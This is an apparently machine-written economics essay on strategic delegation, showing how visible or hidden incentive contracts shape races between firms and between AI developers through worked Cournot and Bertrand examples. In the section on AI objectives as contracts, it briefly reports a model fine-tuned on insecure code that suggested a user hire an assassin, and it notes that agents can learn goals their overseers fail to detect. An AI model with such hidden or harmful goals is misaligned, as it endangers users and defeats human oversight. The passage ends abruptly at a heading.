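# Racing between AI developers when their agents' incentives are visible or hidden

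## Incentives for agents as moves in a race

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to an agent whose objective differs from one's own, in order to change how rivals behave. Economists developed the idea for owners who pay their managers partly on sales, and for people who send lawyers or other representatives to bargain for them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice when they set objectives for AI agents that write code, run experiments or sell services in competition with another developer's agents. A developer can make its agents pursue speed or market share more aggressively than its own profit would justify, hoping that rivals will expect aggressive competition and hold back. Whether that works, and how intense the race becomes, depends a good deal on what rivals can see of the agents' objectives.

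### The order of moves

Two developers compete for one market, or for one discovery that only the first to arrive can patent. The developers are the principals, who set the incentives and bear the result, and their AI systems are the agents. First, each developer fixes an incentive contract, the rule for what its agent tries to maximise. For a manager, this is a pay formula. For an AI agent, it is the reward function or other objective used in training, or the agent's standing instructions. Each developer then either sees the other's contract or doesn't. Next, the agents choose output, effort or speed. Finally, the developers receive payoffs based on the real value of the prize and the real cost of the effort, regardless of what their agents were trying to maximise.

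The simplest version of such a race is a contest in which each side spends unrecoverable effort to raise its chance of winning a prize. In the standard form, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If the first side spends x, its rival spends y, and the prize is worth V, the first side's expected payoff is V·x/(x + y) − x. If the prize is worth 100 to both developers and the rival spends 25, the first developer's best reply is also 25. This gives it a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25, and any other effort gives it less. The same is true for the rival, so these choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Race intensity, the total effort (or output, or speed) that the competitors choose, is 50 in this example.

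If one developer trains its agent to act as though winning were worth 144, the agent spends 35 against a rival spending 25. The prize is still worth only 100 to the developer, so its expected payoff is 58.3 minus 35, or 23.3, down from 25. The incentive weight is the extra value that the agent's objective puts on winning beyond its worth to the principal. Here it lowers the developer's expected payoff by 1.7 because the rival still spends 25, and a distorted objective benefits a developer only if it changes what someone else does.

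A rival may respond to greater aggression by backing down, in which case the actions are strategic substitutes, or by matching it, in which case they are strategic complements. The contest has both. The best reply to an effort of 16 is 24, the best reply to 25 is 25, and the best reply to 36 is 24 again. So a developer that raises a small effort leads its rival to raise its own, while one that raises an already large effort leads its rival to cut back.

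Race intensity is separate from how much safety developers give up for speed, although models of AI races often tie the two together. In the idealised race of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe development moves it forward one step at a cost. Unsafe development moves it one and a half steps without that cost, but adds to the risk of a setback if the company wins. A company in that game can go faster only by taking more risk. A real developer can also race harder by buying more computing power, without dropping any tests.

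### Schelling's delegate

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why one might send someone with other goals. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to take his word for it. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim becomes true and the seller must accept no more than $16,000 or lose the sale. This is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action that one would not otherwise want to take when the time comes.

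An agent can make a commitment credible, as the bet does, in two ways. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, provided that the other side sees both the instructions and their rigidity. In Schelling's example, a buying agent's board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Alternatively, the principal can bring in somebody with their own incentives. A motor insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents. AI agents fit both descriptions rather well, because they have standing instructions and a trained objective that can serve as their own incentives.

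Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility". He also pointed out that if two people bargain by letter, and each signs a binding offer before the other's arrives, they end up bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. Two developers that fix aggressive objectives at the same time, each unaware of the other's choice, are in a similar situation. But a race, unlike a sale, does not need both sides to agree, so the developers lose money through wasted effort rather than a lost deal.

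### Guessing at a contract

When a rival cannot see the contract, it has to guess, so a theory of the race must account for that guess. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a small bargaining example to show what is needed. Player 1 makes a low or a high offer. If player 2 accepts the low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. Accepting the high offer reverses the amounts, and refusing either offer leaves both with nothing. A high offer followed by acceptance is a Nash equilibrium as long as player 2 plans to refuse low offers. But that plan is not credible, because a player 2 who received a low offer would rather take $1 than nothing. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's plan to make sense at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In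 this example, only the low offer followed by acceptance meets that standard.

Now player 2 can hire a delegate. A tough contract pays the delegate for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, and a weak contract pays her for accepting any offer. If player 1 can read the contract, player 2 picks the tough one and gets the high offer. A high offer earns player 1 $1 under either contract, while a low offer earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. So if he knows only that player 2 has hired a delegate, he makes the high offer when he thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough.

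A sequential equilibrium includes such guesses in the solution. It specifies what each player believes at every point where they cannot tell what has happened before. Each action must be the best one given those beliefs, and the beliefs must match the strategies wherever play actually goes. Beliefs are much less constrained at points that play never reaches, so the example has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, player 2 hires a delegate who is probably tough, and player 1 offers high. In the other, player 2 hires nobody, because player 1 would think any delegate who appeared was too likely to be weak. Much of the later debate about hidden incentives is over which of these beliefs are reasonable.

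### Four degrees of sight

Economists call visible contracts observable and hidden ones unobservable. Neither pair of terms is precise enough, because there are at least four situations, and the theoretical results differ among them.

A contract is fully visible when rivals know its exact terms, and know that it is binding, before they act. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, assumed that the contracts are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They showed that every Pareto optimal outcome (one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off) can then become the unique equilibrium of a delegation game. Visible incentives therefore do not necessarily make competition fiercer, since principals can also use visible contracts to hold each other to cooperation.

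A rival may see the contract with error, for example through an outside test of an AI agent's aggressiveness that is right 95 times in 100. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise removes the advantage of moving first. In equilibrium the second mover has already worked out what the first mover will do, so he treats any surprising signal as an error and ignores it. The first mover knows this, so he has no reason to stick to a move meant only to influence the second mover. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on players never randomising. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where the first mover is somewhat unpredictable and the signal is therefore informative, and its outcome comes close to the full first-mover outcome when the noise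 is small.

A rival may see the true contract with some probability and otherwise see nothing. An authentic leak of an agent's instructions is an example. Unlike a rival relying on a noisy test, a rival that sees the contract can trust what it sees and react in full. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) lists the probability of observation among the factors that determine whether delegation benefits the principal.

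*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) argued that a contract the rival never sees cannot serve as a precommitment, at least when an ordinary contract would already solve the usual problems between principal and agent. However, a rival who does not see the contract may still see that he is facing a delegate, as player 1 does in Koçkesen and Ok's model, and this affects the result.

Costly observation further blurs the line between visible and hidden incentives. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader gives the same equilibrium payoffs as no observation. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied a contest in which the second mover pays for a more or less precise signal, and found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. If a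 developer publishes an AI's objective but rivals must work to verify it, the commitment could plausibly keep its value or lose it.

None of this helps if the principal can secretly change the contract afterwards. Schelling noticed this problem in his own example, where the seller of the house can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal and the delegate do not renegotiate once play has begun. That assumption has some basis when the agent is human, since a manager with a signed contract can object to a new one. An AI agent cannot hold its developer to a contract, and the developer can renegotiate alone by retraining the agent or rewriting its instructions. If the developer can replace its published instructions without anyone noticing, the contract is strategically equivalent to a hidden one.

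### An AI agent's objective as a contract

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares designing an AI agent's rewards to writing a manager's contract. Designers cannot specify a reward for every situation, just as employers cannot write a contract that covers every contingency, and the agent fills the gaps in its own way. The AI "contract" also has several layers. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then tunes it to produce answers that human raters would score highly or that fit a set of written principles. The developer then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users generally do not see. A rival might know one layer but not the others.

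The clearest difference between AI agents and human delegates is pay. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, the delegate needs a fee and hiring has its own cost, so delegation can only be worthwhile if the two total less than $4. An AI agent needs no fee and takes no share of the prize. It also doesn't dislike work in the way most people do, and Hadfield and Koh write that designers can "ostensibly" write reward functions that rule out shirking. Training costs money, but a developer that is already training an agent can make it put more weight on winning at little extra cost. But *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how much text to let it process, and in that model the principal must again offer the agent a payment contract. A company that rents its agents from an outside supplier may be closer to that situation than to one where it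 can freely choose how much weight its agents put on winning.

Agents also differ from employees in that they can be copied. A developer that changes an agent's objective changes every copy at once, whereas a hundred salespeople put on the same aggressive commission will react in different ways, some of them cautiously. Changing the objective therefore has a stronger effect than changing the commission, but it is also more dangerous. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent can make correlated mistakes, which do not average out.

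The most awkward difference is that an agent's trained objective may not be the one its developer intended. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers tuned a language model to write insecure code, and the model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that training can produce conflicts between an agent's goals and its principal's, and that human supervisors struggle to detect them. Strategic delegation can therefore involve up to three objectives: the one the developer announces, the one it sets, and the one the agent learns. Rivals have to deal with the learned objective, but the developer may not know it either, so even full disclosure of the reward function would leave everyone partly uncertain about it.

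In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish two problems that can arise when agents act for principals. They define a delegation game as two games over the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and one with the principals'. A problem of control arises when an agent does not serve its own principal, and a problem of cooperation arises when agents serve their principals but together produce a bad result. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a fast road worth 6 and a slow one worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the fast road or 2 on the slow one. Each car does better on the fast road whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, although they would have averaged 4 by splitting up.

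The paper then bounds how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available. The bound grows with the gap between each agent's preferences and its principal's, with the agents' incompetence, and with their failure to cooperate. The paper also proves that perfect control does not prevent large losses. In some games with two players and two actions, faithful and fully competent agents have a single equilibrium and lose nearly everything that was available. This is discouraging for a race between developers because the loss can occur without any malfunction.

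Sourbut and colleagues take the agents' objectives as given and say that they do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. That response is the subject of strategic delegation. The paper's framework treats a gap between an agent's objectives and its principal's as a failure of alignment, but a developer that rewards its agent for aggression creates the gap deliberately.

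### The preference selection game

Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often wants a bargaining delegate who is less desperate for agreement than the principal is. With human delegates there are practical limits to this, because the principal has to find somebody with the right preferences or pay somebody to act as though they had them. Those limits are much weaker with AI agents. Hadfield and Koh sketch a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain over a surplus. They warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the surplus. Each side might make its agent a little more willing to walk away than the other's, until both agents walk away from a deal that both principals wanted.

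Hadfield and Koh offer this as a possibility and do not solve the game. They also do not say whether the players see each other's reward functions before the bargaining starts. This matters because a tougher agent can frighten the other side into conceding only if the other side knows, or believes, that the agent is tougher.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, gives an example of the upstream choice in which two parties pick agents to negotiate a contract. The first party chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to give its agent a market-price tool, which raises efficiency and shifts bargaining power towards the second party. In the only equilibrium, both parties deploy cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both had used expensive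 models and no tool, their payoffs would have been 3.91 and 4.23.

So individually sensible choices of agent can leave both sides worse off, which supports the general worry. The example is weaker support for a race to the bottom. The numbers are illustrative, the first party loses only 0.01, and part of the problem is that both parties skimp on quality, which has nothing to do with aggression. The example also assigns payoffs directly to each pair of agents, so it cannot distinguish a design the rival saw from one it did not.

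Nobody seems to have published a model that combines hidden incentive contracts with an AI race, though the closest papers each cover part of the problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), developers race while their internal capabilities become observable only after a lag. This hides progress rather than incentives, so a developer might know exactly how hard a rival's agents will push but not how far they have got, or the reverse. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the companies choose between safe and unsafe development themselves instead of delegating the choice to an agent. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) treats the choice of an algorithm as a strategic commitment and links it to the older work on managers, but its firms set prices and choose how fast their algorithms learn. For AI developers, the answer has to come from general models of owners, litigants and contestants,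 with the developer as the principal and the AI system as the agent.

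## Visible incentives commit and hidden ones do not

The oldest of these general models deal with company owners who pay their managers partly for sales. In 1958 the economist William Baumol suggested that large firms might pursue sales instead of profit. John Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) explained why owners who want only profit might encourage this. A manager who earns a bonus for sales will produce more, and competitors who expect that will produce less. The argument requires competitors to know about the bonus.

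### Paying managers for sales

Fershtman and Judd's game has two stages. First, two owners simultaneously choose their managers' contracts. The managers then learn demand, costs and the terms of both contracts, and simultaneously decide how much to produce. Each manager maximises α times profit plus (1 − α) times sales revenue, where α is set by the owner in the contract. If α is 1, the manager cares only about profit, and a lower α adds a reward for sales. The owner keeps the profit after paying a salary just high enough for the manager to take the job.

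Since profit is revenue minus cost, the manager in effect maximises revenue minus α times cost. With an α of 0.4 and a product that costs 10 a unit to make, the manager behaves as though it cost 4. Vickers used a slightly different contract, which *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) also adopts. It adds a fixed bonus for every unit produced, so with a bonus of 6 and a cost of 10, the manager again acts as though the cost were 4. Under both contracts, the incentive weight works as a cost discount in the manager's decisions, though the owner still pays the full production cost.

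The two contracts have different effects when a product costs nothing to make. Profit and revenue are then equal, so no mixture of them can make the manager more aggressive, but a bonus per unit still can. A developer whose software is almost free to copy would need something like Vickers's per-unit bonus.

### Two firms and a margin of 30

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price minus the unit cost is 30 minus their total output. If the first firm makes x and the second makes y, the first earns (30 − x − y)x, so its best output is (30 − y)/2. Likewise, the second firm's best output is (30 − x)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 10. The margin is then 10, so each firm earns 100. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed firms that compete by choosing quantities.

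If only the first owner gives its manager a visible discount of d, that manager's best reply becomes (30 + d − y)/2, while the rival's is unchanged. Solving the two together gives outputs of (30 + 2d)/3 for the first firm and (30 − d)/3 for its rival, with a margin of (30 − d)/3. The first owner's real profit is therefore (30 − d)(30 + 2d)/9, which is highest when d is 7.5. The first firm then produces 15 and earns 112.5, and its rival produces 7.5 and earns 56.25. These are also the outputs of a Stackelberg game, in which one firm produces first and the other sees its output and responds. The contract gives the first owner the advantage of moving first even though the managers act at the same time.

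If both owners can do this, each has to allow for the other's discount. When the second owner gives a discount of e, the first firm's output is (30 + 2d − e)/3, the margin is (30 − d − e)/3, and the first owner's best choice of d is (30 − e)/4. Each owner's discount is the best response to the other's only when both are 6. Each firm then makes 12, the margin falls to 6, and each earns 72. In Fershtman and Judd's general formula, the equilibrium discount for two firms with equal costs is one fifth of the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the unit cost. The gap here is 30, so the formula also gives 6.

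The contract looks odder when the unit cost is lower. With a unit cost of 10, a discount of 6 means an α of 0.4, so the manager's objective is 40% profit and 60% sales. With a unit cost of 5, the same discount would require an α of −0.2, so the owner would be penalising the manager for profit even though the contract is meant to increase the owner's profit.

If each owner can choose only between no discount and a discount of 6, the profits are as follows, with the first owner's listed first.

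| | Second owner gives no discount | Second owner gives a discount of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First owner gives no discount | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| First owner gives a discount of 6 | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each owner does better with the discount whatever the other does, but both earn less than if neither had used it. Fershtman and Judd explain that each owner acts as a leader toward the other firm's manager, and neither owner accepts the role of follower. Total output rises from 20 to 24 and joint profit falls from 200 to 144. Customers benefit from the lower price, and if one firm has lower costs, its share of production also rises, so Fershtman and Judd count the result as a gain in efficiency. In an AI race, the extra 20% might be speed instead of goods, and it is much less clear that anyone outside the race would benefit.

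The distortion does not go away quickly as more firms join. With three firms, the equilibrium discount is still 6, and each firm earns 27 instead of the 56.25 it would earn without delegation. With ten firms, the discount is about 2.7. Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows without limit. A monopolist has no reason to distort its manager's incentives, so the problem mainly affects industries with a few large competitors, which fairly describes frontier AI.

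Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also studied managers who produce one after another under public contracts. With two firms and the same margin of 30, the first manager gets no discount and produces 10, while the second gets a discount of 10 and produces 15. Their firms earn 50 and 75. Without managers, the firm that moves first would produce 15 and earn 112.5. The first manager holds back because the second manager's contract guarantees an aggressive response, so visible incentives can shift the advantage from the firm that moves first to the one that moves last.

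### What the managers must be free to do

All of this depends on managers who react to the other owner's contract. Fershtman and Judd point out that if demand and costs were certain, an owner could order its manager to make exactly 10. No contract the other owner chose would change that manager's output, so the other owner's best output would also be 10. The ordinary Cournot outcome is therefore an equilibrium even with visible contracts, and both owners prefer it to earning 72.

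Fershtman and Judd answer that an owner who does not yet know the state of the market wants a manager who can adjust to it, and such a manager can also adjust to a rival's contract. But uncertainty about costs makes the distortion less attractive. With a highest possible price of 40 and an average unit cost of 10, a standard deviation of costs equal to a fifth of the average raises the equilibrium α in their formula from 0.40 to about 0.43. The owners move a little closer to plain profit maximisation, and more so when the firms' costs vary independently.

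An AI developer has a similar choice. It can give its agents a fixed budget of computing power to spend regardless of what rivals do, or it can give them an objective and let them respond to rivals, who could then pressure them into backing down.

### Hiding the contracts

When contracts are hidden, the rival's manager acts on a guess about the other firm's contract. Changing the real contract does not change that guess, so the owner has to treat the rival's output as fixed. Fershtman and Judd divide the effect of a small change in α into a direct effect on the firm's profit and an indirect effect through the rival's reaction. Hidden contracts remove the indirect effect, and the owner then does best with an α of 1, which means no distortion.

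Suppose everybody expects both firms to keep their discounts of 6 and make 12 each. One owner secretly drops the discount. Its manager now makes the output that earns the most profit against 12, which is (30 − 12)/2, or 9. The margin rises to 9 and the owner earns 81 instead of 72. The other owner can do the same calculation, so nobody can keep expecting both firms to make 12.

A secret discount does no better when the rival expects ordinary behaviour. If the rival produces 10, a manager with a hidden discount of 6 produces 13. The margin is 7, so the owner earns 91 instead of the 100 it could have had. The rival also suffers, earning 70, but it couldn't cut its output in response because it didn't know about the discount.

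The only stable outcome is for each firm to make 10. If one firm expects its rival to make 12, it will make 9, but a rival that foresees this will make 10.5, to which the best reply is 9.75, and so on towards 10. Hiding the contracts therefore slows the race, cutting total output from 24 to 20. The owners are better off because they can no longer use the contracts against each other, which hurt them both.

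Fershtman and Judd defend their assumption that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that firms rarely change such contracts and that managers who compete repeatedly would presumably learn each other's incentives. They add that every owner would want its manager's incentives to be common knowledge. That is true, but an owner would gain even more from a false announcement that its rival believed. Suppose one owner announces the discount of 7.5 that made its firm produce 15, and the rival believes it and produces 7.5. The owner can then secretly give its manager no discount. The manager produces 11.25 and the firm earns about 126.6, compared with 112.5 if the announcement had been honest. A sensible rival will therefore put little weight on an announcement it cannot check.

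A visible contract raises the same difficulty if the parties can change it after signing. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain that if a principal and an agent can renegotiate freely at any point, the agent must always act as the principal would want at that moment. If two developers each publish an objective with a discount of 6, both are tempted to retrain their agents before the competition starts, because a developer that retrains alone earns 81 instead of 72.

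### Katz's neutrality result

Katz showed that this result is not limited to firms that choose quantities. He compared a game that principals play themselves with the same game played by agents under hidden contracts. Both versions have the same possible Nash equilibrium outcomes, so hidden delegation adds no new ones.

The result requires two conditions to be common knowledge. The first is that some contract solves the standard principal-agent problems, which arise because an agent may avoid effort that the principal cannot monitor, or may need extra pay to bear risk. For instance, a manager who does not mind risk might pay the owner a fixed sum and keep all the profit, which would give her every reason to run the firm well. The second condition is that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. If the manager disliked long hours more than the owner did, she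 might not work as the owner would have, even under this contract.

Under these conditions, any equilibrium with hidden contracts is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If an agent's action were not its principal's best reply to the other side's behaviour, the principal could secretly switch to the contract that solves the agency problems and share the gain with the agent. Nobody outside would notice or respond, so the original contract could not have been part of an equilibrium. Any Nash equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium under delegation, because each principal can give its agent a contract that makes it act as the principal would have.

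The output game has only one Nash equilibrium, so by Katz's result the two firms still produce 10 each when contracts are hidden. In a game with several equilibria, hidden contracts cannot add another outcome, but they don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Koçkesen and Ok point out that the result also has little bearing on games in which one side moves after the other, or in which rivals can see whether a principal has hired an agent.

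If most contracts are hidden in practice, the result is a problem for the whole theory of strategic delegation, because almost all its applications assume that contracts are visible. Koçkesen and Ok think most are hidden. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos are less worried, citing Scalera and Zazzaro's argument that firms competing to hire managers may well publish contract terms. Regulators in many countries also require listed companies to announce what they pay their managers, but Katz had already questioned the value of such announcements because they give the amount paid without the rule that determined it. A rival who reads that a manager earned $3 million cannot tell whether she would have earned more by selling another thousand units. Similarly, a developer that publishes its agent's revenue or test scores does not reveal the agent's reward function.

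Katz's conditions seem to fit AI agents fairly well in theory. A developer doesn't have to pay its agent for bearing risk, and if it can train the agent to maximise the developer's own payoff, it has the contract the first condition requires. The conditions fit less well when training produces an objective nobody intended, because the developer may then be unable to switch secretly to a faithful agent.

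### When firms compete on price

So far, visible incentives have made competition fiercer and hiding them has calmed it, because the outputs are strategic substitutes. Prices for similar but not identical products are usually strategic complements, since a firm that expects its rival to charge more will charge more itself. Fershtman and Judd find that the best distortion then changes sign.

In a second example, each firm chooses its margin over cost. Its unit sales equal 33, minus its own margin, plus half its rival's margin. Without delegation, each firm sets a margin of 22, sells 22 units and earns 484. Economists call this a Bertrand equilibrium, after Joseph Bertrand, who criticised Cournot and argued that firms should be modelled as choosing prices.

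If both owners can commit visibly, each makes its manager act as though every unit cost 3 more than it does. The managers raise their margins to 24, sell 21 units each, and earn 504 for their owners. In Fershtman and Judd's terms, α is above 1, so the owners penalise sales. Even an owner that imposes such a surcharge alone raises its profit slightly, from 484 to 486.2. The rival earns 501.8 because it can raise its price without imposing a surcharge on itself.

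Hiding the contracts removes this restraint. If everyone expects margins of 24, an owner can secretly drop the surcharge, let its manager cut the margin to 22.5, and earn 506.25 instead of 504. The other owner can gain in the same way, so the only stable outcome is again a margin of 22 for each. Prices fall and total sales rise from 42 to 44, so in this market hiding the incentives makes competition more intense.

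Sklivas reached the same two conclusions in his own model. When incentives are visible, firms that choose quantities move closer to perfect competition, and firms that choose prices move closer to collusion. Katz's result is consistent with both, because hidden contracts return each market to where it would have been without delegation. Hiding the contracts therefore weakens competition when firms choose quantities and strengthens it when they choose prices.

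Fershtman and Judd think their theory is more convincing for price competition, since visible contracts make both owners richer there and neither has a reason to try to get out of them. They also describe a case in which one firm sets a price and the other sets a quantity. The price-setter pays its manager to produce too much, hoping that the other firm will cut its output, while the other firm may pay its manager to hold back and keep prices high.

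AI developers probably compete on both quantity and price. A developer has to decide well in advance how much computing capacity to build or rent, which looks like a choice of quantity, but it can change the price of access to its models in a day. A developer that wanted to commit its agents visibly might therefore give aggressive incentives to the agents that plan capacity and gentle ones to the agents that set prices. For speed of development, it would first have to know whether rivals respond to a faster opponent by slowing down or by speeding up.

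### A rival who sees imperfectly

Bagwell's result on noisy observation implies that a nearly visible contract may still fail to commit anyone. A small version of the output example illustrates this numerically.

The first firm makes either 10 or 15 units. The second firm gets a report of this choice that is right 95% of the time, then makes either 10 or 7.5. If both make 10, each earns 100. If the first makes 15 and the second makes 7.5, the first earns 112.5 and the second earns 56.25. If the first makes 15 and the second makes 10, they earn 75 and 50. If the first makes 10 and the second makes 7.5, they earn 125 and 93.75. With perfect reports, the first firm chooses 15, because the second will see this and make 7.5.

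If reports can be wrong, a second firm that is sure the first will choose 15 treats a report of 10 as a mistake and makes 7.5 regardless of the report. But then the first firm would rather make 10 and earn 125, so the second firm's certainty was unfounded. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises has both making 10, with the second firm ignoring any report of 15. An error rate of 5% therefore removes the first firm's whole advantage, and a rate of 0.1% would too. The same argument applies to a contract that commits a manager to high output, if the rival sees only a slightly unreliable report of its terms.

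The example also has the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens used to challenge this result. The first firm makes 15 with 95% probability and 10 with 5% probability. The second firm always makes 7.5 after a report of 15. A report of 10 is equally likely to be correct or an error, and after seeing one the second firm makes 7.5 with probability 3/7. The first firm expects to earn about 111.4 from either choice, slightly less than the 112.5 it would earn under perfect observation.

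This restores commitment but makes the account less plausible. The first firm is indifferent between its two choices, so it has no reason of its own to make 15 exactly 95% of the time, yet it must do so to keep the second firm in doubt. In another mixed equilibrium, the first firm makes 15 only 5% of the time and earns about 100.9, barely more than it would without commitment power. Choosing among these outcomes requires a theory of which equilibrium players settle on, and van Damme and Hurkens offer one that favours the outcome close to Stackelberg's.

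Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended this result to games with any number of players. Unless payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game with perfect observation has a close counterpart when observation is slightly noisy. However, Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found an economically ordinary case where this fails. If the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, no mixed equilibrium of the noisy game comes close to the outcome with perfect observation. AI developers that depend on a few suppliers of chips or computing power could be in roughly this position.

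Small costs of observation can threaten commitment as well as noise can. Morgan and Vardy's result on these costs holds for both quantity and price competition, so it undermines commitments to be gentle as well as commitments to be aggressive. But Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational. They used a standard model called quantal-response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. A follower who knows that leaders make mistakes has a reason to look at what the leader actually did. The most extreme results about imperfect visibility therefore depend on rivals who reason more perfectly than real developers probably do, but the basic result about contracts that nobody can see does not depend on noise or observation costs.

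### Which preferences survive

The same division between visible and hidden objectives appears in work on the evolution of preferences, where nobody chooses a contract. Players act on inborn preferences, and the types with higher material payoffs become more common. The firms in the output example can be treated as these players, with their discounts as the inborn preferences.

If firms can see each other's types, a firm with a discount of 7.5 earns 112.5 against an ordinary firm, more than the 100 that each of two ordinary firms earns when they meet. Aggressive types therefore spread, and if firms vary only in the size of their discounts, the discount settles at 6. If types are invisible, ordinary firms keep producing 10, and an occasional firm with a discount of 6 earns 91 and dies out. More generally, Ok and Vega-Redondo proved in 2001 that when players cannot observe each other's preferences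 and the population divides into many small groups, caring only about one's own material payoff is stable across a wide range of games.

The requirement that there be many groups matters when only a handful of developers are racing. With a hidden discount of 6, the aggressive firm earned 91 instead of a possible 100, but its rival earned only 70. In a large population the rival's loss makes no difference, because the aggressive type competes for survival with thousands of firms earning 100 elsewhere. If there are just two firms, and investors back whichever does better, the aggressive one wins. Hidden aggression can therefore help a firm when relative success decides who stays in the race.

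*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible kind of preference and finds that, when players can see each other's preferences, an outcome has to be efficient to be stable. In the output example, the efficient outcome is for each player to make 7.5 and earn a profit of 112.5. A population in which everyone makes 10 can be invaded by newcomers who recognise each other, make 7.5 when they meet, and make 10 against everyone else. Aggression wins under visibility only when such conditional preferences are unavailable. Visible contracts could support cooperation in a similar way in Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's model.

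Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, a conclusion Katz reached by a different route. They also found that in this case every strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates does worse, is stable. Making 10 each is a strict equilibrium, so it is stable as long as preferences stay hidden. But they showed that even a very small chance of observing the other side's preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium like this one.

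## How hidden incentives can still commit

Hidden incentives can have some force as commitments when a rival can work out roughly what a contract contains or has some chance of seeing it. They can also have some force when a rival has to move first and prefers not to find out what the contract would make the agent do. The argument that hidden contracts cannot commit anyone rests on the fact that a rival cannot react to something it never sees. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) granted that this intuition may be convincing but added that "the formal analysis is not obvious". Even where a hidden contract works as a commitment, the principal may lose that effect if it can secretly change the contract later.

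### Pay that commits by accident

Katz's result holds when some contract fully solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, but he thought this condition would typically fail. When it fails, terms that a principal writes only to share risk or make the agent work may also commit the agent against rivals.

The two-firm output example shows how this could happen. As before, the price minus the unit cost is 30 minus total output. Suppose the unit cost includes 3 for the manager's own effort. A manager who kept the whole profit would weigh that effort against the full margin and act as the owner would. But profits are uncertain and the manager dislikes risk, so the owner gives her only half. She still does all the work, so she acts as though each unit cost 3 more than it does.

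If only one firm has trouble with a risk-averse manager, it makes 8 units and its rival makes 11. They earn 88 and 121, before the first firm's owner pays the manager for bearing risk. If both firms have this problem, each makes 9 units and earns 108, compared with 100 when the owners run the firms themselves. This happens without either manager seeing the other's contract, because each only needs to know that firms in this industry have trouble with risk-averse managers.

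An owner could still gain 2.25 by secretly getting its manager to make 10.5 against a rival making 9. But it would have to give her all the profit, and she would want more pay for the extra risk. As long as that extra pay is more than the gain, the owner keeps the contract as it is and the rival's guess is correct. The commitment is credible because avoiding the extra pay gives the owner a reason for the contract that has nothing to do with rivals.

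Agency problems can also make an agent too aggressive. An owner may pay an agent for sales because they are easier to measure than profit. A developer might likewise reward its AI agents for finishing tasks, which it can count automatically, and neglect costs that appear months later. Even without seeing the reward function, rivals with the same measurement problem could guess that the developer's agents will be hasty.

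However, the developer cannot choose how much commitment this produces. If the measurement problem justifies a small bonus for speed and the developer offers a larger one to deter rivals, it has the usual reason to secretly remove the excess. Katz's exception therefore explains how hidden contracts can change the intensity of a race, but it does little to help a developer use them to deter rivals.

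### A chance of being seen

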